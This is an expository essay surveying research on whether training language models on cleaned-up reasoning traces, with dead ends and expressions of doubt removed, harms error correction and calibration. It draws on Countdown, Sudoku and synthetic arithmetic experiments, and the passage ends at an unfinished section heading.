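# Does training on cleaned-up reasoning traces erase useful uncertainty?

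## What cleaning removes, and where a model's uncertainty can be found

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. It serves as working space, because everything the model writes later depends on what it has already written. Developers collect finished traces to train further models, but they usually clean them first. They drop traces that end in a wrong answer, and often cut or rewrite the rest to remove wrong attempts, detours and expressions of doubt. Cleaning is meant to avoid teaching the model mistakes, and shorter traces take less compute to train on and to generate. But a model that learns only from cleaned traces may become worse at noticing its own errors, or at telling users when an answer is uncertain.

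Take the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 5. One trace might read:

> Fifty of them are divisible by 2 and twenty by 5. Ten are divisible by both. 50 + 20 − 10 = 60.

Another might read:

> Fifty are divisible by 2 and twenty by 5, so the answer is 70. Wait, maybe that counts some numbers twice. 10, 20, 30 and so on are in both groups, and there are ten of those. So 70 − 10 = 60. I'll check with 1 to 10. There, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10 qualify, which makes six, and there are ten such blocks, so the answer is 60.

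Both traces are right, and most teachers would put the direct one on the board. But only the longer one shows what to do after writing 70. How much that matters depends on how often the trained model will write 70 itself.

### How a model learns from a trace

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one, appends it and repeats, so the probability of a whole trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures in bits how widely the probability spreads over the candidates. If the model is about to write its total and gives 60 a probability of 0.6 and 70 a probability of 0.4, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.08 bits.

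Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training in which the model learns to predict a set of example texts token by token. It minimises the sum of −log p over the tokens of each example, which raises the probability of whatever the examples contain. A model trained on the longer trace therefore learns to write both the premature 70 and the "Wait, maybe" that follows it. The main argument for cleaning, and a reasonable one, is that plain SFT gives a mistake the same weight as its correction.

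In distillation, a student model learns from texts (or token probabilities) supplied by a teacher model. In self-training, a model learns from its own outputs. In both cases, developers usually apply rejection sampling, generating many solutions to each problem and keeping only those that pass a check. *Native Parallel Reasoner* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines its check as the product of two indicators, one for a correct final answer and one for the required format, so a trace enters the training set only if it meets both criteria. Neither indicator depends on whether the reasoning that leads to the answer is sound.

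Reinforcement learning from checked answers needs no example texts. The model attempts each problem several times, a program compares the final answers with the known one, and training makes the better attempts more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a version with 16 attempts per question, in which each attempt gets the weight (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right attempt has a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The company required a certain layout from its first model, R1-Zero, but did not otherwise constrain its reasoning. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces grew longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. Written doubt can evidently arise unprompted, but these results don't establish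 whether it caused any of the improvement, because length and accuracy were rising too.

On-policy self-distillation is a more recent method. The model writes an attempt, and a second copy of the same model, with the solution in its prompt, computes its own probabilities for every token of that attempt. Training moves the first copy, the student, towards the second, the teacher. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q), measures the difference between their distributions and is zero when they agree. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, and Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, both use the student's distribution as P. Zhang, Peng and colleagues found overconfidence after such training.

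Suppose that the student has just finished a correct step and would continue with "Wait" with probability 0.3 and "So" with probability 0.7. The teacher, which has the solution and no reason to stop, gives them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99. The divergence is then 1.12 bits, with "Wait" contributing +1.47 and "So" −0.35. With P and Q exchanged, it would be only 0.45 bits. The form that both groups use heavily penalizes the student for giving some probability to a word to which the teacher gives almost no probability, and at a step like this one that word expresses doubt.

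### Four forms of cleaning

The mildest form of cleaning keeps every trace with a right final answer and discards the rest. Both solutions to the divisibility problem survive it. DeepSeek-AI assembled about 600,000 reasoning examples this way, and also filtered out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. One of the mathematics examples it published still contains "Hmm, okay, let me break this down" and "Wait, that seems too simplified". Filtering by answer removes failed searches but need not remove doubt. However, if hard problems produce both more doubt and more wrong answers, the filter will indirectly reduce the share of traces that express doubt.

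A stricter developer grades the steps as well as the answer, either by hand or with a process reward model, which scores each step. The sentence that ends in 70 is clearly wrong, so the developer removes either that step or the whole trace. If the developer removes only the wrong total, the "Wait" that follows it no longer makes sense. Removing both leaves the direct solution with a check at the end.

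Shortening and rewriting target a trace's length. A developer may keep the shortest correct solution out of many, delete passages that contributed nothing to the answer, or have another model rewrite the trace as a tidy derivation. These methods tend to remove rejected attempts, doubts and checks together, along with much ordinary calculation, so it is hard to tell which loss did the damage, if there was any. A more selective method is to prompt a model to leave out doubt and change nothing else. Much the same team did this in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and found that training on 800 such traces can suppress a model's written doubt.

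A trace can also lack signs of search from the start, because a model that has the solution in its prompt does not need to search for it. In their self-distillation paper, Kim and colleagues took 100 problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved in between an eighth and a half of its attempts, and counted ten doubt markers in its traces, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "perhaps". Without the solution, the model wrote an average of 13,054 tokens per problem, with 182.5 doubt markers. With the full solution in the prompt, it wrote 1,873 tokens, with 8.8 markers. Length fell by a factor of seven and the number of markers by a factor of about twenty, so the markers were about a third as frequent per token.

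The same paper measures how much the extra context c reveals about the right answer y\* to a question x by the drop in entropy, H(y\* | x) − H(y\* | x, c). For a model undecided between 60 and 70, seeing the answer removes all 0.97 bits of uncertainty. The student then learns from a trace that shows no sign of that uncertainty.

### Three places to look for uncertainty

One place to find uncertainty is the spread of the model's probabilities, but this depends heavily on where in the trace it is measured. Once a trace contains "50 + 20 − 10 =", the next token is almost certain to be 60, however likely a fresh attempt was to go wrong two lines earlier. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tried the average probability of the answer tokens as a measure of confidence and found it inflated, because the model has typically committed to an answer before writing it. The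 alternative is to sample the whole solution many times and measure how far the final answers agree. This also captures uncertainty in the steps leading to the answer, but it takes many times the compute. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, rightly treat the two as separate families of estimates.

The second place to find a model's uncertainty is in the doubts it writes down. Kim and colleagues argue in the paper on information allocation that written doubt differs in kind from doubt that stays inside the network, because a model conditions its later text on the words it has already written. They call unwritten uncertainty "informationally inert". This is somewhat too strong, since later tokens in a standard language model also draw on the internal activations at earlier positions, so an unwritten assessment still has some effect. But a written doubt does seem to give the model something explicit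 to answer. Counting doubt markers is a rough way to find written doubt, since words like "check" or "actually" can also occur in confident sentences.

The third is stated confidence, the probability of being right that a model reports with its answer. It is easy to get, even from a commercial model that exposes nothing else, but it is often too high. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models from early 2025 and found that they often reported more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. Stated confidence also depends heavily on how the model is asked. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), the same model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to give a number.

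### Measuring confidence and accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its rate of success, so that of all the answers it gives with confidence 0.8, for example, 80% are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

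ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose a model gives 50 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 30 are right, and 50 with confidence 0.6, of which 30 are also right. Accuracy is 0.6 in both bins. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. In the example, the confident half contributes 30 × 0.1² + 20 × 0.9² = 16.5 and the other half 30 × 0.4² + 20 × 0.6² = 12, which gives 28.5 / 100 = 0.285. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is p and the model reports q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its derivative with respect to q is 2(q − p),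 so the score is lowest when q = p. Damani and colleagues could therefore subtract the Brier score from the usual reward to train for accurate confidence and right answers together.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, directly measures whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which neither of those two numbers does. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The model in the example scores exactly 0.5, so its confidence carries no information about which answers to distrust. Zhang and colleagues prefer a stricter version that gives no credit for ties, on which the model scores 0.25. If the model instead reported 0.6 for all 100 answers, its ECE would drop to zero and its Brier score to 0.24, but its AUROC would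 still be 0.5. A model can be perfectly calibrated on average while its confidence is useless for finding its mistakes, so a low ECE after a new kind of training is not impressive by itself.

Accuracy can also be measured in more than one way. With k attempts per problem, avg@k is the mean share of attempts that are right, and pass@k is the share of problems solved at least once. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives the expected pass@k for a problem as 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the others has an avg@8 and a pass@8 of 0.5, while a model that solves every problem half of the time has the same avg@8 but a pass@8 of 0.996. Training that narrows a model's search could therefore lower pass@k without changing avg@k.

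Researchers estimate pass@k from n samples, c of them correct, as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one correct sample out of four, this gives a pass@2 of 0.5. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives 0.44 when p is the observed success rate of 0.25. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warns that using the observed rate this way underestimates pass@k.

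### When the measures come apart, and when doubt is useful

Written doubt, token probabilities and stated confidence do not rise and fall together. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared ordinary chat models with versions of them after SFT on long traces from DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level science questions, two models' wording became much more hesitant, with little or no matching drop in their confidence as measured from token probabilities. The decisiveness of one Llama model's wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its token confidence rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.79. A Qwen model's decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, and its token confidence fell much less, from 0.91 to 0.82. In contrast, a Qwen3 model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces was more decisive in its wording, but less confident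 in its token probabilities, than another model from the same base.

Stated confidence and token probabilities also differ. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested four non-reasoning models on multiple-choice questions. Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for numerical stated confidence. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer or withhold it. In a model that Damani and colleagues had trained on checked answers, the AUROC was 0.72 for answer probability and 0.50 for stated confidence, although the two were almost equally overconfident, with an ECE of 0.36 and 0.37. Token probabilities don't always have a clear advantage. When Lee and Lee trained the same base model on mathematics, token probabilities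 led stated confidence by 0.60 to 0.45 on mathematics, but only by 0.51 to 0.50 on unfamiliar kinds of question.

Uncertainty in any of these places is worth preserving only if it is useful, and it might be useful in two ways. The first is that it might predict errors. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) examined 5,455 traces and trace summaries from seven models and found that the quarter without any hedging words were right 96% of the time. Hedging distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as stated confidence did (a mean AUROC of 0.75 for each). Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.79, so hedging contained information that stated confidence did not. Part of the effect is presumably that easy questions provoke no hedging, but the signal can still help a user decide which answers to check. This pattern also depends on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced only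 seven unhedged traces, of which four were right.

Doubt might also lead to a correction. In the paper on information allocation, Kim and colleagues cut off failed attempts at various points, inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. Around 15% of the failed attempts then reached the right answer. Some attempts also recover when the model continues without the phrase, so doubt does not account for the whole 15%. But when the cut came nine tenths of the way through, the model almost never recovered without the phrase and sometimes did with it. Doubt that models produce unprompted is much less well targeted. When reasoning models questioned a step with no visible error, they were on a wrong path only 24% of the time. Kim and colleagues defend such checks on the grounds that nothing else would flag a silent error, which is fair as long as a needless check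 only adds some text and does not lead the model to abandon a right answer.

These two uses conflict, because a doubt that leads to a successful correction ends in a right answer, which makes doubt a weaker predictor of error. Pandey and colleagues allow for this by dividing the number of hedging words by one plus the number of checking words. If "wait" and "maybe" count as hedges and "check" as a check, the longer solution to the divisibility problem scores 2 / (1 + 1) = 1 and the direct one scores 0. Their rule would correctly accept the direct solution at once. But the rule works only because the models it was tested on hedge when a problem is hard. If a model trained only on direct solutions never hedges, all its answers score 0, and the rule accepts the wrong ones too.

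## Number puzzles: training on the shortest solution or on the whole search

Number puzzles allow an unusually clean test of whether a model benefits from seeing wrong attempts in training, because a program can produce traces with or without them in any quantity and check every answer. The usual choice is Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. In an example from Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, the numbers are 96, 11, 78 and 22, and the target is 16. The direct solution takes three steps:

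> 96 − 78 = 18. 22 ÷ 11 = 2. 18 − 2 = 16. Goal reached.

A program that has to search for the solution writes something more like this, in condensed form:

> 96 − 78 = 18, leaving 11, 22, 18. 22 − 11 = 11, leaving 18, 11. 18 − 11 = 7, not 16. Back to 18, 11. 18 + 11 = 29, not 16. Back to 11, 22, 18. 18 − 11 = 7, leaving 22, 7. 22 − 7 = 15, not 16. Back to 22, 7. 22 + 7 = 29, not 16. Back to 11, 22, 18. 22 ÷ 11 = 2, leaving 18, 2. 18 − 2 = 16. Goal reached.

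The longer trace contains the whole direct solution and four dead ends. With four numbers, there are 24 options for the first step, then 12 for the second and 4 for the third. That makes 1,152 possible sequences, so most searches hit some dead ends.

### Stream of Search

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model on traces like the longer one. They wrote 12 search programs based on either depth-first search, which follows one line of operations to its end before turning back, or breadth-first search, which extends several lines at once. Simple measures, such as how far the sum of the remaining numbers is from the target, guided the programs. Each program recorded its search as text: the current numbers, the goal, every operation it tried, every return to an earlier point and every check against the target. It did not record its estimates of which options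 looked promising.

The group generated 500,000 problems with targets between 10 and 100, held out a tenth of the targets for testing, and trained two 250-million-parameter models from scratch. The direct model was trained only on the best path to each solution, while the search model was trained on search traces that weren't filtered for correct answers. Only 57% of those traces reached the target, so the search model's training data included about 285,000 solved problems, compared with 500,000 for the direct model. On new puzzles with familiar targets, the search model solved 51.3% and the direct model 25.7%. On targets absent from training, the search model solved 49.0% and had a similar lead. These targets are only weakly out-of-distribution, since the game and the range of numbers stayed the same.

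The search model's better result is unsurprising given how the two models were trained and tested. They had the same architecture, problems and number of training updates, but search traces are much longer, so the search model learned from many more tokens. It also wrote much more during the test. Its successful searches visited 75 states on average, and a puzzle counted as solved if the correct path appeared anywhere in the trace, whereas the direct model had a single attempt.

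Further training on its own output improved the search model modestly. After three rounds of rejection sampling, which dropped failed searches but kept the dead ends inside successful ones, it solved 55.6% of puzzles with familiar targets and 53.3% of those with new ones. Reinforcement learning with a reward for short, correct traces raised these figures to 56.5% and 54.2%, and cut arithmetic errors from 2.2 per trace to 0.7. Successful searches also shortened to around 65 states. The improved models solved about 4% of a set of puzzles that none of the 12 programs could solve, so they were doing more than copying those programs.

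### The same compute spent on separate attempts

A direct model can also use extra compute at test time by making many independent attempts, and Qin and colleagues tested it this way. They trained small models from scratch (17 million parameters for Countdown, 38 million for Sudoku) until their loss stopped improving. The backtracking model learned from the complete traces of a depth-first search. The direct model learned only the successful paths from those same traces, with unsolved puzzles left out, so it saw no more solutions than the backtracking model.

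They then compared the two models at an equal number of arithmetic operations per puzzle. Long traces take a lot of computation because each new token draws on all the earlier ones, and the operations needed for this grow with the square of the length. By their formula, one trace of 4,096 tokens from the Countdown model takes about as many operations as 23 attempts of 256 tokens, although it is only 16 times as long as one attempt.

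Given equal compute, the direct model did better than the backtracking model on Countdown at every budget, but the backtracking model did better on hard Sudoku grids, where only about 20 of the 81 cells are filled in.

This is the most serious challenge to the Stream of Search result, but it depends on how one scores the direct model. Qin and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if any of the attempts was right, which assumes a perfect checker that takes no compute. When they took the most frequent answer instead, the direct model did about as well as with a single attempt. The assumption is reasonable for Countdown, where anyone can check the arithmetic. Majority voting also suits Countdown poorly, because many puzzles have several solutions. But most questions people ask a language model have no such checker, and for those a model that can find and reject its own wrong answers would be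 more useful.

The backtracking model lost on Countdown partly because it copied a mediocre search. The depth-first program it imitated solved only 57% of the training puzzles, and the more dead ends the program hit on a puzzle, the more the model tended to hit. The direct model found most of its solutions within ten attempts. Enlarging the backtracking model from 3 million to 144 million parameters brought no improvement, although the direct model did improve with size. In Sudoku, where the program solved nearly every grid, both models improved with size.

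The traces were also too wordy. The researchers trained another version on traces that left out the last step of each line of search, which the model then had to work out without writing it down. These shorter traces omitted routine calculation but kept the backtracking. The new version solved 124 of the 200 test puzzles, compared with 102 for the original, and roughly matched the direct model. A mixture of 32 search strategies also helped, but not enough to beat the direct model.

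The researchers attribute the difference between the games to depth. Countdown with four numbers takes three steps, while a hard Sudoku takes 50 or 60, and any of them can go wrong. To test this, they chained two Countdown puzzles together, and the direct model's lead shrank or reversed. They also shortened each Sudoku by filling in ten more cells, which narrowed the backtracking model's lead at 38 million parameters but had no clear effect at 17 million. Each test used only 200 puzzles, so the evidence is suggestive, but the explanation is plausible. If one early mistake ruins a long solution, a model that can return to the mistake wastes less work than one that has to start again.

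### What reinforcement learning did to each model

Qin and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning from checked answers to both Countdown models, using puzzles the models had already seen. The backtracking model improved at every budget. With the longest traces, it solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles, compared with 57% for the program it had learned from. Its searches also became less like the program's.

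The direct model improved more narrowly. It now solved a little over 40% of the puzzles in a single attempt, more than any of the handwritten searches solved with so little compute. But its attempts became so similar that making more of them hardly helped. Before this training, it could already solve those puzzles at least once in 64 attempts, so training made it solve them more reliably. This raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for large k.

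These results give a better reason for keeping dead ends in the training data than the original comparison did, because they show that dead ends leave reinforcement learning something to improve. But even after reinforcement learning, the backtracking model only matched what the direct model had achieved with a checker before any reinforcement learning. The starting point also matters for models already trained on ordinary text. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) reports that the same reinforcement learning on Countdown brought Qwen-2.5-3B to about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B to only 30%. Those two models differ in too many ways for this to count as evidence about search traces alone.

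### Learning from mistakes without learning to make them

Plain SFT would also teach the model to produce dead ends. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by leaving wrong steps out of the loss. Half of its 500,000 training examples were direct solutions, and the other half each contained the correct opening of a solution, one wrong step and a special marker that means "backtrack". Training therefore made the model more likely to output the marker after an error, without making the error itself more likely.

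The new data did little good on its own. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote each solution straight through, it solved 28.9% of puzzles with familiar targets, compared with 28.6% after training on direct solutions only. A 3-billion-parameter model fell from 34.0% to 27.6%. The gain came from a search at test time. A program sampled up to 32 continuations, set aside those that contained the marker, and returned the remaining one to which the model gave the highest probability. This raised the smaller model's accuracy to 70.7%. When the program also went back one step from some of the rejected continuations and tried again, accuracy rose only to 73.5%. The marker was evidently more useful for rejecting bad candidates than for backtracking.

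One of their results favours clean traces. Yang and colleagues trained the model on the correct paths that this search had found. These paths presumably contained no dead ends, because the search drops a step when it goes back. After one round, the model's straight-through accuracy rose by about 40 percentage points, to nearly that of the search. The model learned far more from direct solutions it had found itself than from those a program had supplied.

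Moon, Park and Song (2024), in *Guided Stream of Search*, suggest why the origin of a trace might matter. They gave a Stream of Search model the first steps of a known solution as a hint. The model solved 73% of the training puzzles when given one correct step and 92% when given two. But the more of the solution they supplied, the less probable the resulting trace was under the model, and they feared that training on such traces would damage its ability to search.

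To fix this, they inserted the correct steps into the model's own failed searches. Suppose the model had reached 11, 22 and 18 in the puzzle above, and had tried 22 − 11 and 18 − 11 without success. The method picks one of those two branches at random, replaces it with 22 ÷ 11 = 2, deletes everything after that point and lets the model continue. Any dead ends before the replacement remain. After SFT on the successful traces and then reinforcement learning, the model solved 74.8% of puzzles with familiar targets and 73.3% with new ones. Reinforcement learning without the guided traces gave 65.1% and 65.9%.

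*Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (Moon, Park and Song), a later version of the work, compares the method with ordinary self-training on correct traces, before any reinforcement learning. On familiar targets, ordinary self-training raised pass@1 from 55.3% to 62.3%, but pass@32 fell slightly, from 77.1% to 76.6%. Guided self-training gave almost the same pass@1, 62.7%, but a pass@32 of 96.8%. Filtering by answer made the model more reliable on puzzles it could already solve, while the guided traces helped it solve others. On competition programming problems, where the search consists of writing and repairing whole programs, the advantage was smaller (a pass@32 of 33.9% against 30.4%). Traces written using the known answer can therefore still preserve the search.

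### From dead ends to written doubt

Countdown traces include failed attempts but no expressions of doubt. "7, not 16" reports a comparison whose result is certain, and the search backtracks on the next line because the comparison failed. Nothing in the text estimates whether an approach is probably wrong, and the traces omit the search programs' own rough estimates. Researchers who delete the dead ends from such a trace therefore remove only search steps. The scores also provide little information about honesty, since a search that reaches the length limit and a confident wrong answer both count as failures.

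The backtracking marker is closer to a self-assessment, because the model has to judge that the last step was bad. But four fifths of the errors in the training examples were wrong arithmetic or the use of numbers that the puzzle did not supply. Noticing these is mostly a matter of checking the arithmetic and the numbers used, which is much easier than doubting a valid step that won't lead to a solution.

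In *ASTRO*, a project at Meta, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to mathematics in ordinary language. A Llama model proposed eight next steps at each point in a solution, completed the solution 16 times from each step, and scored the step by how often those completions reached the right answer. The researchers then chose a path that visited up to two wrong answers before the right one, and had the model rewrite it as continuous prose. Wherever the path turned back, they inserted a fixed phrase that began "But wait, are we solving the problem correctly so far? Hmm..." and then expressed uncertainty. After some of the good steps, they inserted the same question and a statement that the solution seemed correct.

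For comparison, they trained a second copy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the same number of direct solutions to the same problems, taken from the same search trees. Both copies then went through the same number of reinforcement learning steps. The figures are percentages of problems solved in a single attempt.

| Training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65.8 | 37.5 | 10.0 |
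| SFT on direct traces | 65.8 | 45.2 | 16.7 |
| SFT on search traces | 69.6 | 51.9 | 13.3 |
| Direct traces, then reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 60.5 | 27.1 |
| Search traces, then reinforcement learning | 81.8 | 64.4 | 30.0 |

After reinforcement learning, the model that had seen search traces led on all three tests, but only by two to four points. On each test, the direct version achieved at least 85% of that model's improvement over the original. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the lead there is less than one problem. The paper also gives different AIME scores for SFT on search traces in different places, 16.3% and 13.3%. The comparison did not control for answer length. Kim, Goyal and colleagues point out that accuracy and the number of backtracks rose together during reinforcement learning, with correlations above 0.8. As with R1-Zero's lengthening traces, this does not show that one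 caused the other.

The doubt in these traces is artificial, since the researchers knew which answers were wrong when they inserted it, but it could still teach a model something. The same question comes before both verdicts, so a model that learns to predict the verdict has to pick up some signs of whether the work so far is sound. It is hard to tell from accuracy alone whether the model did so. The direct traces also lacked both the dead ends and the expressions of doubt. A third set, with the dead ends but without the inserted phrases, would have shown which one accounted for the small advantage.

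## Synthetic arithmetic: error-free solutions or mistakes followed by corrections

The Stream of Search comparison did not hold the number of training tokens equal, but Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) did in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic word problems. One model saw only error-free solutions, while others saw solutions with mistakes, each immediately followed by a correction. The error-free solutions therefore lacked the mistakes and the signals to go back, but neither kind of solution contained written doubt.

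A program generates the problems, which resemble school exercises. Each problem states how various quantities depend on one another, in scrambled order, and asks for one of them. In part of the researchers' example, each dance studio has 17 school daypacks and each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks. The number of film studios at Central High is the sum of those two numbers, and each film studio has 12 more school daypacks than its messenger backpacks and Central High's film studios put together. All arithmetic is modulo 23 (only the remainder after division by 23 counts), which keeps the numbers small and leaves the order of the steps as the main difficulty. In condensed form, the solution begins:

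> Dance studio's school daypacks: 17. Film studio's messenger backpacks: 13. Central High's film studios: 17 + 13 = 7. Film studio's school daypacks: 12 + 13 + 7 = 9.

The typical mistake is to start on a quantity too early. A model that begins with the film studio's school daypacks can't compute them because it doesn't yet have the number of film studios, and it can't delete what it has written. To imitate this mistake, the program writes the name of a quantity that can't be computed yet, adds a special marker that means "go back", and then continues with a correct step. At an error rate of r, it inserts a mistake before each step with probability r, and after each inserted mistake it adds another with probability r. This gives an average of r / (1 − r) mistakes per step, or one per step at a rate of 0.5. The mistakes take up tokens, so the models trained on them saw fewer problems.

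### More mistakes in training, fewer in the answers

The models were about the size of the smallest GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One group trained on problems with up to 15 operations and was tested on problems with up to 23. Another trained on up to 21 and was tested on up to 32. The table gives the percentage of the longest problems that each model solved with every step correct. The question came either before or after the description of the quantities.

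| Error rate in training | 23 operations, question last | 23 operations, question first | 32 operations, question last | 32 operations, question first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (error-free) | 77.7 | 78.3 | 84.0 | 85.3 |
| 0.05 | 83.9 | 78.8 | 86.9 | 86.3 |
| 0.1 | 90.6 | 81.7 | 87.2 | 90.4 |
| 0.2 | 91.6 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 92.1 |
| 0.4 | 90.6 | 90.2 | 94.8 | 89.3 |
| 0.5 | 93.6 | 94.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |

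Each figure is the best of four results, from two training runs and two ways of generating the answer, so small differences between rows mean little. But the trend is clear, and the gains of 8 to 16 points at the highest rate are large. They appear only on problems longer than those in training, because the error-free model already solved more than 99% of problems of the lengths it was trained on.

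The extra text the model writes during the test explains little of this. At an error rate of 0.2, the model went back less than 0.3 times per problem in its correct solutions, and on the longer problems those solutions contained almost no unnecessary calculations. At a rate of 0.5, it went back two to four times.

A model trained on this many mistakes seldom makes more of them, because no single mistake is common. Ye and colleagues give the example of a step with two correct continuations and eight wrong ones. At an error rate of 0.5, each correct continuation has a probability of 0.25 and each wrong one 0.0625, so a program that always takes the most probable continuation will choose a correct one. A program that sampled in proportion to the probabilities would still pick a mistake half of the time. If one mistake were especially common, as the premature 70 in the divisibility problem might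 be, it could be more probable than any correct continuation, and even a program that always takes the most probable continuation would then choose it.

The researchers also tried masking the mistakes, which means leaving them out of the training loss, as Yang and colleagues did on Countdown, but this was unnecessary. At an error rate of 0.1, accuracy averaged over all the tests was 94.8% with masking and 94.9% without it. At a rate of 0.5, it was 97.7% with masking and 97.5% without it. At the highest error rate, masking did reduce the number of times the model went back.

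### Detecting a mistake and acting on it

The model trained on error-free solutions made more mistakes, but many of them could be detected from its internal activations. Ye and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict whether a quantity was ready to compute. The probe was right 99% of the time over all quantities. In about 60% of the cases where the model made a mistake, the probe flagged the quantity as not ready just after the model had written its name. This rate is lower because a model tends to make mistakes where its internal estimate is wrong, but it is still far above chance because the probe rarely flags a quantity that is ready.

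Ye and colleagues suggest that a model can make a mistake even if its activations register it, because the signal comes too late. Before writing a quantity's name, the model has to process every quantity at once, and only afterwards can it focus on what the named quantity depends on. By then, a model trained on error-free solutions can only continue with a calculation, because a calculation follows every name in its training text.

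A probe can also learn to solve a task itself, and then its accuracy is weak evidence about the model. The main probe adjusted very few weights but trained on up to half as many tokens as the model had. A second version adjusted more weights but needed only 0.25% as many tokens, and it was also 99% accurate, so most of the information was probably in the model already.

The researchers then used the probe to trigger corrections. A program ran the probe after each sentence and, if it flagged a mistake, deleted the sentence and let the model try again, up to ten times per solution. On problems with 23 operations, this raised accuracy from 78% to 80%, while training on corrections raised it to as much as 95%. Beam search, which extends several candidate solutions at once and keeps the most probable, helped even less than the probe.

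Ye and colleagues conclude that correcting errors is a different skill from detecting them. I would make a narrower claim because of one of their controls.

 

When a perfect detector replaced the probe, the model trained on error-free solutions did much better, so it could often find the right step by trying again but lacked a reliable cue to do so. The probe is a worse cue than its 99% accuracy suggests, because the program keeps trying until some sentence passes, and the mistakes that the probe misses will pass. The experiment therefore suggests that training on error-free solutions can leave a model's internal signal of error largely intact without teaching the model to act on it. That signal might still help the model report its confidence, even if it never leads to a correction.

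### Late corrections and fake mistakes

If the signal is already there, a little further training might be enough to teach a model to use it. Ye and colleagues tried this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additions to them. They started from the model trained on error-free solutions, which averaged 91.8% accuracy over all the tests, and trained it further on solutions with an error rate of 0.2. With the smallest additions, accuracy fell to 85.2% without masking and 90.5% with it, so masking mattered here. With the largest, accuracy was 91.8%, no higher than before the further training. These runs used at least half as many tokens as the original training, so the lack of improvement was not due to too little data.

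Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, raised the average to 96.9%, compared with 96.2% for a model trained from the start on solutions with mistakes. But it used as many tokens as the original training, so it was in effect a second round of pretraining. Training on solutions with mistakes in both rounds worked about as well.

Real mathematics texts rarely come with labelled mistakes, so the researchers also tested fake ones. They took the name of a quantity from a later step of the correct solution, inserted it early, and added the marker. This requires no understanding of the problem, and some of the "mistakes" are valid steps. At an error rate of 0.1, fake mistakes gave an average accuracy of 95.5%, slightly more than the 94.9% from real ones. At a rate of 0.5, accuracy fell to 74.6%, far below the error-free model's. Masking didn't prevent the drop (73.1%), which suggests that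 the model wasn't just copying the mistakes. It had probably seen the marker after so many valid steps that it learned to reject them. Drawing the fake mistakes from any quantity that the solution had not yet mentioned, whether or not it was needed, helped less, with an average of 93.5% at best.

### Do larger language models show the same gap?

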